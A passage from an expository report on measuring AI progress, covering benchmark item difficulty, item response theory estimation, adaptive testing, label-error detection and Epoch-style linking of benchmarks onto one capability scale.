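*Beyond the Mean* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such splits. It compared successive models item by item and found that items with low initial accuracy mostly improved, while items with high initial accuracy mostly got worse. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if nothing had changed, so anyone who sorts items by difficulty should not use the same answers to measure the change. But Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and better in law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse, which suggests that some of the movement depended on the model family and the subject, not only on chance.

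### What measured difficulties show

Direct measurements of item difficulty are still fairly scarce. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) estimated the difficulty of mathematics competition problems, Codeforces programming problems and Lichess chess puzzles from the results of people who had attempted them. It rescaled each set of difficulties to run from 0 to 1. The last two columns of the table give the difficulty of example problems near the 10th and 90th percentiles.

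| Set | Mean | Standard deviation | Near 10th percentile | Near 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competitions | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Codeforces | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Lichess | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Perfectly even spread | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The mathematics problems are spread fairly evenly across the difficulty range. The chess puzzles are the most concentrated, with about four-fifths of them in roughly a third of the range. None of the three sets appears to cluster at a single difficulty. This is unsurprising, since competitions have to separate people of very different ability, and nobody had filtered these problems to keep the ones AI models failed. Problems that are hard for people also may not be hard for models.

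Ding and colleagues also used the results of thousands of language models to estimate item difficulties for three existing benchmarks, including GSM8K and WinoGrande. When they asked people which of two items was harder, many had trouble judging WinoGrande items but not GSM8K items. People apparently can't easily see what makes one WinoGrande item harder than another for a model, so the benchmark's makers could hardly have spaced the difficulties by judgement.

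Difficulty labels can show that a model does better on easy problems than on hard ones, but they can be too coarse to show how far apart the groups are in difficulty. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects new problems from programming competitions, but according to Ding and colleagues only a fraction of them have ratings from the original sites. Some of those ratings are just categories, and nobody had put the different sites' ratings on a common scale.

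Much more item-level data became available in 2026, when Jiang and colleagues released OpenEval, which holds more than eight million responses to over 225,000 items from 64 datasets. They examined 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, using 72 models released after June 2024, and found that a substantial share had become very easy. But they measured difficulty by the share of models that fail an item, so two items that nearly every model solves get similar difficulty scores even if one is much harder than the other.

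The study by Sun and colleagues, which found 10 of 25 benchmarks to be clearly uneven, avoids much of this problem by fitting an IRT model. For most of the benchmarks, they used 12 language models ranging from 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, with up to 32 attempts at each item. Even with this wide range of ability, any method of this kind struggles with items that no model solves, because the results show that an item is hard but not how hard. The estimated difficulty then depends mainly on the statistician's starting assumptions. This is a particular problem for benchmarks built from items that models fail, because they have almost no correct answers at release, when a forecaster would most like to know whether the items cluster.

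### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Sorting problems into tiers narrows the range of difficulty within each tier, at least as human experts judge it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

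The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the first score, but the correction can't explain much of the rise. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a model scoring 5% overall would have scored only 8.6% on the rest (5/58).

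Scores on MATH, an older set of competition problems, rose from 6.2% in 2021 to 94.8% in 2024, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). Tier 4 scores rose over about the same range in 14 months, perhaps because its items are more similar in difficulty or because models were improving faster.

Some evidence suggests that the difficulties had an upper limit. After that test, GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so none of the 43 is far beyond what models could do in September 2026. About 95% of the problems were too hard for the best model at launch, and nearly all were within reach 14 months later. Whether that range is narrow depends on how much ability improved over those months, which has to be measured on something other than Tier 4, such as the same models' gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Clustering is a reasonable conjecture,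 supported by the sorting into tiers, but nobody has demonstrated it because there are no published difficulty estimates for the individual problems.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a best model score of 0.37% at release in March 2026. A revision in April raised this to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize then reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

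The rise looks less like a single leap when the July score is included. The two steps are about equal in percentage points (30 and 33), but the first is much larger in logits (4.5 against 1.4). The 4.5 figure is fragile because it depends on a score as low as 0.5%.

The score depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all providers alike. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in its working context, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In logits, that difference is larger than the whole rise from March to September on the comparable scores. Comparing the 99.9% with the March score therefore mixes a change of model with a change of harness.

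ARC-AGI-3 gives a model less credit for finishing a level the more actions it needs compared with people, so its score is not simply the share of games solved. Some of the rise could therefore come from newer models using fewer actions on levels that earlier models could already finish, and the item curves for right and wrong answers don't apply directly.

The benchmark's design gives good reasons to suspect that its items cluster in difficulty. Its makers looked for tasks that people find manageable and models don't, and each game takes many actions, which tends to compress differences in difficulty. Testing these arguments would take results for each level from models of widely varying ability, all run on the same harness, with completion recorded separately from efficiency.

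## Estimating ability from item-level results

An IRT fit starts from a table of each model's right and wrong answers to each item. The models' abilities and the items' difficulties are unknown, so the fit has to estimate both from the same answers.

### From answers to ability

The fit relies on the likelihood, which is the probability that the IRT model assigns to the answers that actually occurred. Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let P be the chance of success on the item curve. If answers are independent once ability is taken into account, the likelihood of the whole table is a product over its cells:

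L = ∏ P^x (1 − P)^(1 − x)

A right answer contributes P to the product, and a wrong one contributes 1 − P. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the abilities and item parameters that maximize L.

Suppose three items have a = 1 and known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a model solves the first two but fails the third. If its ability were 0, the likelihood would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or 0.27. At an ability of 2 it would be 0.23. The likelihood peaks at 0.33 when θ = 0.80, where the expected number of right answers is exactly two. In the Rasch model in general, the most likely ability is the one at which the score curve equals the observed score, so it makes no difference to the estimate which items the model solved.

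When items differ in discrimination, a model's estimated ability depends on which items it solves. The maximum-likelihood estimate sets the sum of a(x − P) over all items to zero, so each answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination, a. In a benchmark of 100 items of difficulty 0, half with a = 2 and half with a = 0.5, one model might solve 40 of the a = 2 items and 30 of the others, while a second solves 30 and 40. Both score 70%, but the first has an estimated ability of 0.70 and the second 0.34.

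Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found this pattern in MMLU results from several thousand language models. On the high school government and politics questions, models with similar average results fell into separate bands of ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. The bands nearly merged when the averages were weighted toward items with higher discrimination. As they point out, the equation above guarantees this merging, so it doesn't show that the families are alike.

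If a model solves every item, the likelihood keeps rising as its ability θ increases, so θ has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The same is true of the difficulty of an item that every model solves or every model fails.

### Three methods of estimation

Joint maximum likelihood estimates every ability and every item parameter directly. It usually alternates between updating the abilities with the item parameters held fixed and updating the item parameters with the abilities held fixed, until the estimates stop changing. Takayama and Shimizu use this scheme and warn that it may converge to a solution that isn't the best one.

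Joint estimation is also biased when there are few models or few items. Suppose two models have a true gap of one logit and attempt a very large number of Rasch items. Only the items that exactly one of them solves are informative about the gap, and the stronger model solves 73% of those. The joint fit places each such item midway between the two models. A 73% chance of solving an item corresponds to an ability one logit above the item's difficulty, so the fit puts the stronger model one logit above the midpoint and the weaker model one logit below it, for an estimated gap of two logits. With N models, the fit inflates gaps by a factor of roughly N/(N − 1), an excess of about 9% for 12 models and under 1% for 114.

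Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this by not estimating the abilities at first. It assumes that they follow some distribution g, usually a normal one, and averages over it. The likelihood of one model's answers becomes

∫ ∏ P^x (1 − P)^(1 − x) g(θ) dθ

The fit finds the item parameters that maximise the product of these integrals before estimating each model's ability. This works well for a large random sample of school pupils, but AI researchers tend to hand-pick the models they test. *Lost in Benchmarks?* used eight strong models and deliberately added four much weaker ones, so their abilities were far from normally distributed.

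Bayesian estimation starts with a prior distribution over the abilities and item parameters, which describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the answers. It then produces either a full range of plausible values, often computed by Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, or only the most probable set, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Hofmann and colleagues use sampling to calibrate the items and MAP to estimate each new model's ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses MAP for both item parameters and abilities, because priors keep the estimates stable when items far outnumber models.

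Priors also give perfect scores a finite ability estimate, but the estimate depends largely on the prior. If a model solves all of 100 items with difficulty 0 and discrimination a = 1, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 puts its ability at 3.4, and a standard deviation of 2 puts it at 4.5. A one-logit jump at the top of a Bayesian scale is therefore worth checking under a different prior.

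### Fixing and linking scales

The ability scale has no natural zero, and item-level results cannot determine its unit either, since doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving every discrimination changes no prediction. The analyst has to choose both. (The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting a = 1, which leaves only the origin free.)

Studies commonly set the mean ability of their models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 2 then means two standard deviations above that group's average, and adding a few strong models to the group would lower the other models' scores. Takayama and Shimizu standardise each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, so an ability of 1 in psychology is not comparable with an ability of 1 in algebra. They also multiply a by 1.702 inside the item curve, so an item they list with a = 1 would have a = 1.7 without that constant. None of these choices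 affects the size of a jump relative to earlier gains, because changing the origin and unit multiplies every gain by the same factor.

*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends IRT because it allows a direct comparison between AI systems that took different sets of items. The comparison requires that the tests share some items or that some models took both, because the scales of two separately fitted tests are otherwise unrelated.

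Suppose three models took both tests, and their abilities are −1, 0 and 1 on the first scale and 1, 3 and 5 on the second. The second scale is then twice the first plus 3, so a fourth model with an ability of 4 on the second scale would have an ability of 0.5 on the first. Tests that share items can be linked the same way, using difficulties in place of abilities. One can also fit both tests together, giving each shared model a single ability. Epoch links whole benchmarks in a similar way.

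Links between scales can be fragile. If two shared models are one unit apart and each has a standard error of 0.2, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of 0.28. The conversion factor between the scales could easily be wrong by a quarter, and the resulting error grows with distance from the shared models. This matters most for the newest models, which may have been run only on the hardest tests and may be far more capable than any model run on the older ones.

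A link also assumes that both tests measure the shared models in the same way. Takayama and Shimizu linked 6,465 model entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard with 57 from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, using 22 models that appear in both. The Leaderboard data record the probability a model assigned to the correct option, while the HELM data record whether its answer was right. A model that assigns 60% probability to the correct option on every question would average 0.6 on the Leaderboard and score 100% on HELM. The 22 shared models tended to get higher ability estimates from their HELM answers, so the estimates for the 57 models with only HELM records are probably somewhat too high.

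### Item information and the standard error

How precisely a test measures a model's ability depends on how much its items reveal at that ability. An answer is informative if the chance of success changes quickly with ability compared with the randomness of the answer itself. In the two-parameter model the slope of the item curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single answer is P(1 − P). Dividing the squared slope by the variance gives the item information:

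I = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up across independent items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is approximately

SE(θ) = 1 / √(sum of I)

The next table applies this to a benchmark of 100 items with equal difficulty, a = 1 and no guessing.

| Score | Ability above difficulty (logits) | Total information | Standard error of ability | Standard error of score | Items needed for an ability error of 0.20 |
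|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 25.0 | 0.20 | 5.0 points | 100 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 16.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 points | 156 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9.0 | 0.33 | 3.0 points | 278 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.75 | 0.46 | 2.2 points | 526 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 point | 2,525 |

The ability estimate becomes five times less precise as the score rises from 50% to 99%, even though the score itself becomes five times more precise. This is because a percentage point near the top of the score curve corresponds to a much larger difference in ability than one in the middle.

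An apparent jump in ability near saturation may therefore be estimation error. Suppose one model scores 95% on this benchmark and its successor scores 99%. Their estimated abilities differ by 1.65 logits, but the standard error of the difference is 1.1, so the gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The same gap between models scoring 50% and 84% would be almost five standard errors. If the successor had missed one more question and scored 98%, its estimated ability would have been 0.7 logits lower.

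Charts of record scores make this worse, because setting a record depends on luck as well as ability. If the ability estimates for five equally able models each have a standard error of 0.46 logits, the highest estimate will on average be about half a logit too high.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about saturated tests in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They fitted two-parameter IRT models to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a success. On one benchmark of 1,000 hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 differed by nearly five units of estimated ability. Spagliardi and colleagues present this as resolution that the raw scores don't show.

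The second model is safer on these prompts, since it failed one of 1,000 while the first failed 43, a difference very unlikely to be luck. The size of the ability gap is less certain. If all the prompts were equally hard, with discrimination a = 1, the second model's standard error would be about one logit, and one more failure would lower its estimate by 0.7 logits. The real prompts vary, so these figures are only rough, but an ability estimate based on one failure cannot be very precise.

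Adding 100 items whose difficulty matches the ability of the model that scored 95% would reduce the standard error of its ability estimate from 0.46 to 0.18. Items that are informative for weak models are often useless for strong ones. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected the most informative half of the items in MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, at several levels of ability. The halves chosen for abilities of −1 and +1 had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared items divided by all items in either half). Two halves picked at random would have an overlap of about 0.33.

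Guessing reduces information too. A four-option question with a = 1 and a floor of 0.25 provides 0.15 units of information at θ = b, compared with 0.25 for the same question without guessing.

### Shorter tests from calibrated items

Much of AI researchers' interest in IRT comes from the cost of running large benchmarks. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used results from earlier models to choose informative items, and reported that 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 items were enough to estimate a model's score accurately. Every model is given the same 100 items.

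Hofmann and colleagues' method, Fluid Benchmarking, chooses items separately for each model. It gives a model one item, updates the estimate of the model's ability, and then picks the remaining item that is most informative at that ability. They fitted each of the six benchmarks separately, using the 102 models' results, after a single fit across all six had worked less well. They then tested the method on six other models at 61 to 94 points during each model's training.

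Hofmann and colleagues measured how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, rather than how well it predicted individual held-out answers. They also measured how much results fluctuated from one point in training to the next. All the methods used 100 items, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Average error in predicted rank | Fluctuation during training |
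|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage score | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in rank prediction comes from using IRT ability instead of the percentage score, while most of the reduction in noise comes from selecting items adaptively. The result for tinyBenchmarks supports earlier criticism that short IRT-based tests fluctuate too much. Fluid Benchmarking suggests that the fluctuation came from using a fixed set of items.

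In one of their examples, OLMo2-7B's percentage score on 500 random HellaSwag items showed no consistent rise during the last 30% of a training run, but its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept climbing. The model was still improving on items that the random selection mostly missed.

The method is limited when a new model is stronger than all 102 calibration models. The new model will quickly reach the items that no calibration model solved, which all have practically the same estimated difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models.

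### Predicting unseen answers

A direct test of an IRT model is to hide some of the answers, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. *Lost in Benchmarks?* did this with 12 AI models and 41,871 items. Its method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate abilities and another to estimate four parameters per item: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing floor and a ceiling below 100% for items that even very strong models may fail. PSN-IRT predicted 80.0% of the hidden answers correctly, compared with 72.1% for maximum likelihood and 70.7% for Markov chain Monte Carlo.

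That is a clear gain over the older methods, but it doesn't make the item parameters reliable. The full table has 12 answers per item to estimate four parameters, and some of those answers were held back for testing. The paper checked stability by refitting on random subsets of items, and the new parameters had correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the original ones. Refitting with a different dozen models would have been a harder and more relevant test, because the data had plenty of items but few models.

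In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from a larger set of 114 models on 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, models judge which response is better, and the other three have multiple-choice questions. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer and 137 with invalid or tied answers, which left 19,164.

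The fit has two stages. The first estimates the models' abilities, using only items on which stronger models tend to do better and estimating one discrimination for each subset of a benchmark instead of one per item. The second holds those abilities constant and estimates the same four parameters for each item separately, so an unusual item cannot distort the ability scale.

To check the fit, Land and Bikel hid a random tenth of the answers and used the IRT model to predict them. Its log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, was 0.271, compared with 0.339 for a simpler method based only on how often models solve each item. This means the IRT model assigned a typical probability of about 76% to what actually happened, and the simpler method about 71%. Including ability therefore improves the predictions, though an item's solve rate alone is already a good predictor. The fit was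 worst on the subsets with the most suspected labelling errors.

### What the fits reveal about poor items

Land and Bikel mainly aimed to find those errors. They fitted each item twice, once with a ceiling of 100% and once with a ceiling of 0, which lets the item curve slope downwards, as it does when the answer key is wrong. The better the second version fits compared with the first, the more suspicious the item is. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. Some errors came from older datasets such as GSM8K, and others came from rules that marked a response as better because it met a formal requirement.

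The 95% figure depends on the judgement of another AI model, GPT-5.4, which decided which items were mislabelled after reading arguments from strong models on both sides. Misconceptions shared by the models could therefore count as confirmation. A very hard item can also resemble a faulty one if strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel treat a high value as a reason to review an item, not to relabel it.

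Adaptive testing avoids many faulty items even though it doesn't screen for them, because such items usually discriminate poorly and so carry little information. Using a separate list of known errors in MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found on average 0.75 mislabelled items in 100 chosen at random, but 0.01 in 100 chosen by Fluid Benchmarking.

An item can have low discrimination without being faulty. In Takayama and Shimizu's fit, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items in MMLU had a discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of 193 in government and politics. Most of the models had to assign probabilities to the options without first working through the problem. Perhaps few of them could do the mathematics this way, which would explain why the items didn't distinguish between them. The same questions might discriminate well among models that can reason before answering. Item parameters depend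 on the models tested and the test conditions, so a fit made on weak models may undervalue the items that would best measure strong ones.

### Few models, and many relatives

AI benchmarks tend to have many items and few models, the reverse of most school tests, which have few items and many test-takers. Adding items makes the ability estimates more precise, but estimating the item parameters more precisely requires more models. For right-or-wrong answers and a discrimination of a = 1, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 2/√N logits with N independent models, and it is that low only if every model's ability equals the item's difficulty.

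| Study | Models | Items | Smallest possible error in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Benchmarks?* | 12 | 41,871 | 0.58 |
| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 | six benchmarks | 0.20 |
| Land and Bikel | 114 | 19,164 | 0.19 |

The standard error of ability given earlier is calculated as if the item parameters were known, so it understates the true uncertainty, especially in small studies.

Land and Bikel measured the effect of using fewer models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled. This fell to 97% with 57 models, 85% with 15, and 71% with 7. So a few dozen varied models may be enough to find bad labels, but estimating every item's difficulty and discrimination precisely is more demanding.

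One remedy is Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response method, which gets more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to the correct option, where available, instead of a simple right or wrong. A model that assigns the correct option 45% and one that assigns it 5% may both be marked wrong, but the first is closer to solving the item. The evidence comes mainly from simulations in which the true values were known. Starting with 100 models that had right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But the simulations assumed that both kinds of record have the same average for a given ability, which the comparison with HELM calls into question. The probabilities are also unavailable for many leading models.

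Asking the same model again reduces the noise in that model's answers but does not add another independent test-taker.

Public leaderboards offer thousands of models, but many are variants of one another. Suppose 100 models come from 20 families of five, and answers to an item have a correlation of 0.3 within families after allowing for ability. The 100 models provide about as much information on that item as 45 unrelated models (100 / (1 + 4 × 0.3)). Land and Bikel excluded one model from any pair whose right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, and they accept that the effective number of models is still below 114. A lower cutoff would remove more related models but also shrink the sample.

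Two unrelated models will both fail a very hard question, so a method that ignores difficulty will overstate how similar they are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that the excess correlation between models was smaller once an IRT model allowed for item difficulty and discrimination. Conversely, if every current model has the same blind spot, perhaps from similar training data, an IRT fit will wrongly attribute the shared failures to item difficulty, and the affected items may suddenly look easy when a developer trains on different data.

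### Memorised items and dependent answers

Training on benchmark items raises a model's estimated ability without a matching rise in skill. A model that would score 50% on items of difficulty 0, but has memorised a random fifth of the answers, will score 60%, which raises its estimated ability by 0.4 logits. That is two standard errors on a 100-item test, and the cause can't be identified from the total score.

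A capable model should reject wrong answer keys, so one that keeps agreeing with them may have learned them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model built to rate other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the suspected mislabels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its very large training set may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. The model's answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Testing it on new, unpublished items would be more conclusive.

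The last difficulty is the assumption that answers are independent once ability is taken into account. Two items about the same theorem depend on the same piece of knowledge, so success on one makes success on the other more likely even among models of equal ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that this dependence doesn't come from memory, so answering each question in a fresh session, as AI models typically do, doesn't remove it.

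*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) concludes that independence between items holds reasonably well, based on the correlations that remain after an IRT fit. These correlations averaged 0.004 on HellaSwag, where only about 1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20, and 0.002 on GSM8K.

Even a tiny average correlation matters on a long test because it applies to every pair of items. With n equally informative items and an average correlation r, the variance of the ability estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. For 1,000 items and r = 0.004, the factor is 5, so the test is only about as informative as 200 independent items, and the standard error is 2.2 times larger than it would be if all 1,000 were independent. Averages this small are hard to measure and may partly be a by-product of the fit, so the factor of 5 is rough, but it suggests caution about very small standard errors from benchmarks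 with thousands of items.

Analysts can look for the pairs of items with the strongest dependence and then remove or combine them. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a test for whether allowing an extra correlation between two items would significantly improve the fit. Analysts can also build the dependence into the statistical model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives each AI model and each item a position in an abstract space, and the distance between them changes the odds of success. This allows two AI models of equal overall ability to be good at different items, but it requires estimating more parameters from the same small number of AI models.

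## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

An item-level fit needs each model's answer to each question, and many benchmark makers publish only overall scores. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore treat each whole benchmark as if it were one item. Their formula is the two-parameter item curve with new letters:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ(x) is the logistic curve 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark slope. The left-hand side is now the share of questions a model gets right, not its chance of getting one right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's public ranking of models, uses the same formula.

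Ho and colleagues assume that a score rises roughly in a straight line with ability unless the benchmark is much too easy or much too hard, and they use a logistic curve so that the line levels off gradually at both ends. This is reasonable for a benchmark whose item difficulties cluster around a single peak. It fails on the two-cluster benchmark described earlier, where models three units apart in ability both scored about 50%. A fit to that benchmark alone would give the two models equal ability estimates, and only their scores on other benchmarks could correct the error.

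### Comparing models that took different tests

In a small example of how the method links benchmarks, an old model has taken only an easy benchmark, a new model only a hard one, and a third model, released between them, has taken both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy one's difficulty is set at 0.

| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Ability C |
|---|---|---|---|
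| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 4 |

The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 0. The middle model scores 88% on the same benchmark, a logit of 2, so its ability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, a logit of −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above the model's ability, at 3. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, a logit of 1, so its ability is 4.

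So the new model is four units ahead of the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts the missing scores: about 5% for the old model on the hard benchmark and 98% for the new model on the easy one.

The whole comparison depends on the middle model. If it had scored 92% on the easy benchmark, the estimates for the hard benchmark and the new model would both rise by 0.44.

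The example also assumed that the slopes were known. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2, the same four scores would put its difficulty at 2.5 and the new model's ability at 3, so the gap between the old and new models would be three units instead of four. Four scores cannot determine five unknowns (three abilities, one difficulty and one slope). A second shared model would make it possible to estimate the slope. If that model scored 95% on the easy benchmark, its ability would be 3, and it should score 50% on the hard one if the slope is 1 but 73% if the slope is 2.

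### The data and the fit

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, mostly from 2023 onwards. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI used a consistent set-up to run some of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other scores came from outside sources such as developers and public leaderboards. To keep enough overlap between benchmarks, Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three or fewer.

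The fit starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts all of them together to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values (L² regularization with strength 0.1). Like a prior, the penalty keeps ability estimates finite for models with only perfect scores.

As with item-level IRT, the data do not determine the scale's origin or unit. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, the common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 parameters to estimate, with about five benchmark scores for each. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the results very little.

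Least squares gives more influence to benchmarks whose difficulty is close to a model's ability, because their predicted scores change most when the ability estimate changes. With equal slopes, a score of 95% has about 1/28 as much influence on a model's estimated ability as a score of 50%. Old, saturated benchmarks therefore have little effect on the estimates for new models and mainly help place older models on the scale.

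### How well the scale predicts scores

The fitted curves explain about 86% of the variation in scores, and their predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points. For individual benchmarks, the share of variation explained (R²) averages 0.81 among those with more than 40 scores and 0.71 among those with more than 25. Some of the errors follow a pattern that a single ability score cannot capture. Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

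The resulting order of models looks sensible, with abilities of 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.28 for o1 and 2.65 for GPT-5. This is a fairly weak check, because nearly any reasonable average of benchmark scores would also put GPT-5 above GPT-4.

A better check uses data from outside the fit. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated chance, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues took the models that appear in both datasets, fitted a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85:

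time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Most single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but that figure is based on only about ten models, so Ho and colleagues rightly gave it little weight.

The correlation is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds. Newer models tend to do better on nearly everything, so any two measures of progress will correlate strongly across several years of releases. A harder test would be predicting which of several models released in the same few months has the longest time horizon.

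### A trend without dates in the fit

Among models that set a record at release, estimated ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). At this rate, by the formula above, the time horizon doubles about every four months.

Release dates play no part in the fit. If someone shuffled the dates of all 179 models, every ability estimate would stay the same. The fit also makes no use of the computation that went into training. Nothing in the method forces ability to rise steadily, so the roughly straight line that appears when Ho and colleagues plot ability against date is a finding. It could have come out as a staircase or a plateau. (It isn't perfectly straight, and the same paper finds signs that the pace picked up in 2024.)

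The result also holds when the data change. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

Dates can still affect the results indirectly, because developers and leaderboards mostly run new models on new benchmarks. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2025 model therefore relies on a chain of links like the one in the example. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, it will also tend to overestimate the ability of models that do well on them, making the end of the trend look too steep.

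### What goes wrong with new, hard benchmarks

Ho and colleagues think this kind of overestimate is likely. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat part of the curve. If every model scores about 2%, α(C − D) is about −3.9. The benchmark's difficulty could then be 3.9 units above the models' capability if the slope is 1, or 1.3 units above it if the slope is 3. If the best model improves by 0.55 units a year, it would reach 50% in about seven years in the first case and in under two and a half in the second.

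The December 2025 estimates put the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, well beyond the ability of the best models of the time. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in a corrected version of Tier 4. The fit may have overestimated Tier 4's difficulty, or models may have improved faster than the trend.

The problem gets smaller as higher scores arrive and Epoch refits the scale.

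### What benchmark averages lose

Every benchmark score counts as one data point in the least-squares fit, however many questions the benchmark has. MMLU has about 16,000 questions and FrontierMath Tier 4 had 50 at launch, so luck affects a Tier 4 score much more, but the fit does not account for this.

The weighting also depends on how benchmark makers divide their questions into benchmarks. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark points to an ability of 3 and its score on another points to 2. If the two scores have equal influence, the estimate is about 2.5. If the first benchmark had been published as two smaller ones of similar difficulty, the estimate would be about 2.67, even though the model's answers were the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the method to item-level results. They used averages because they wanted to cover a wide range of subjects and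 difficulties, and many benchmarks have no item-level results.

Average scores also don't show why a model improved. A rise from 40% to 50% affects the fit in the same way whether the model got better at every kind of question or learned one trick that a tenth of the questions depend on. Ho and colleagues also mention that faulty questions cap some scores below 100%, but they do not estimate these ceilings.

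### Different set-ups and missing overlap

The outside scores come from people who ran the models with different prompts, harnesses and amounts of computation. When the data include several scores for the same model under different settings, Ho and colleagues use the highest.

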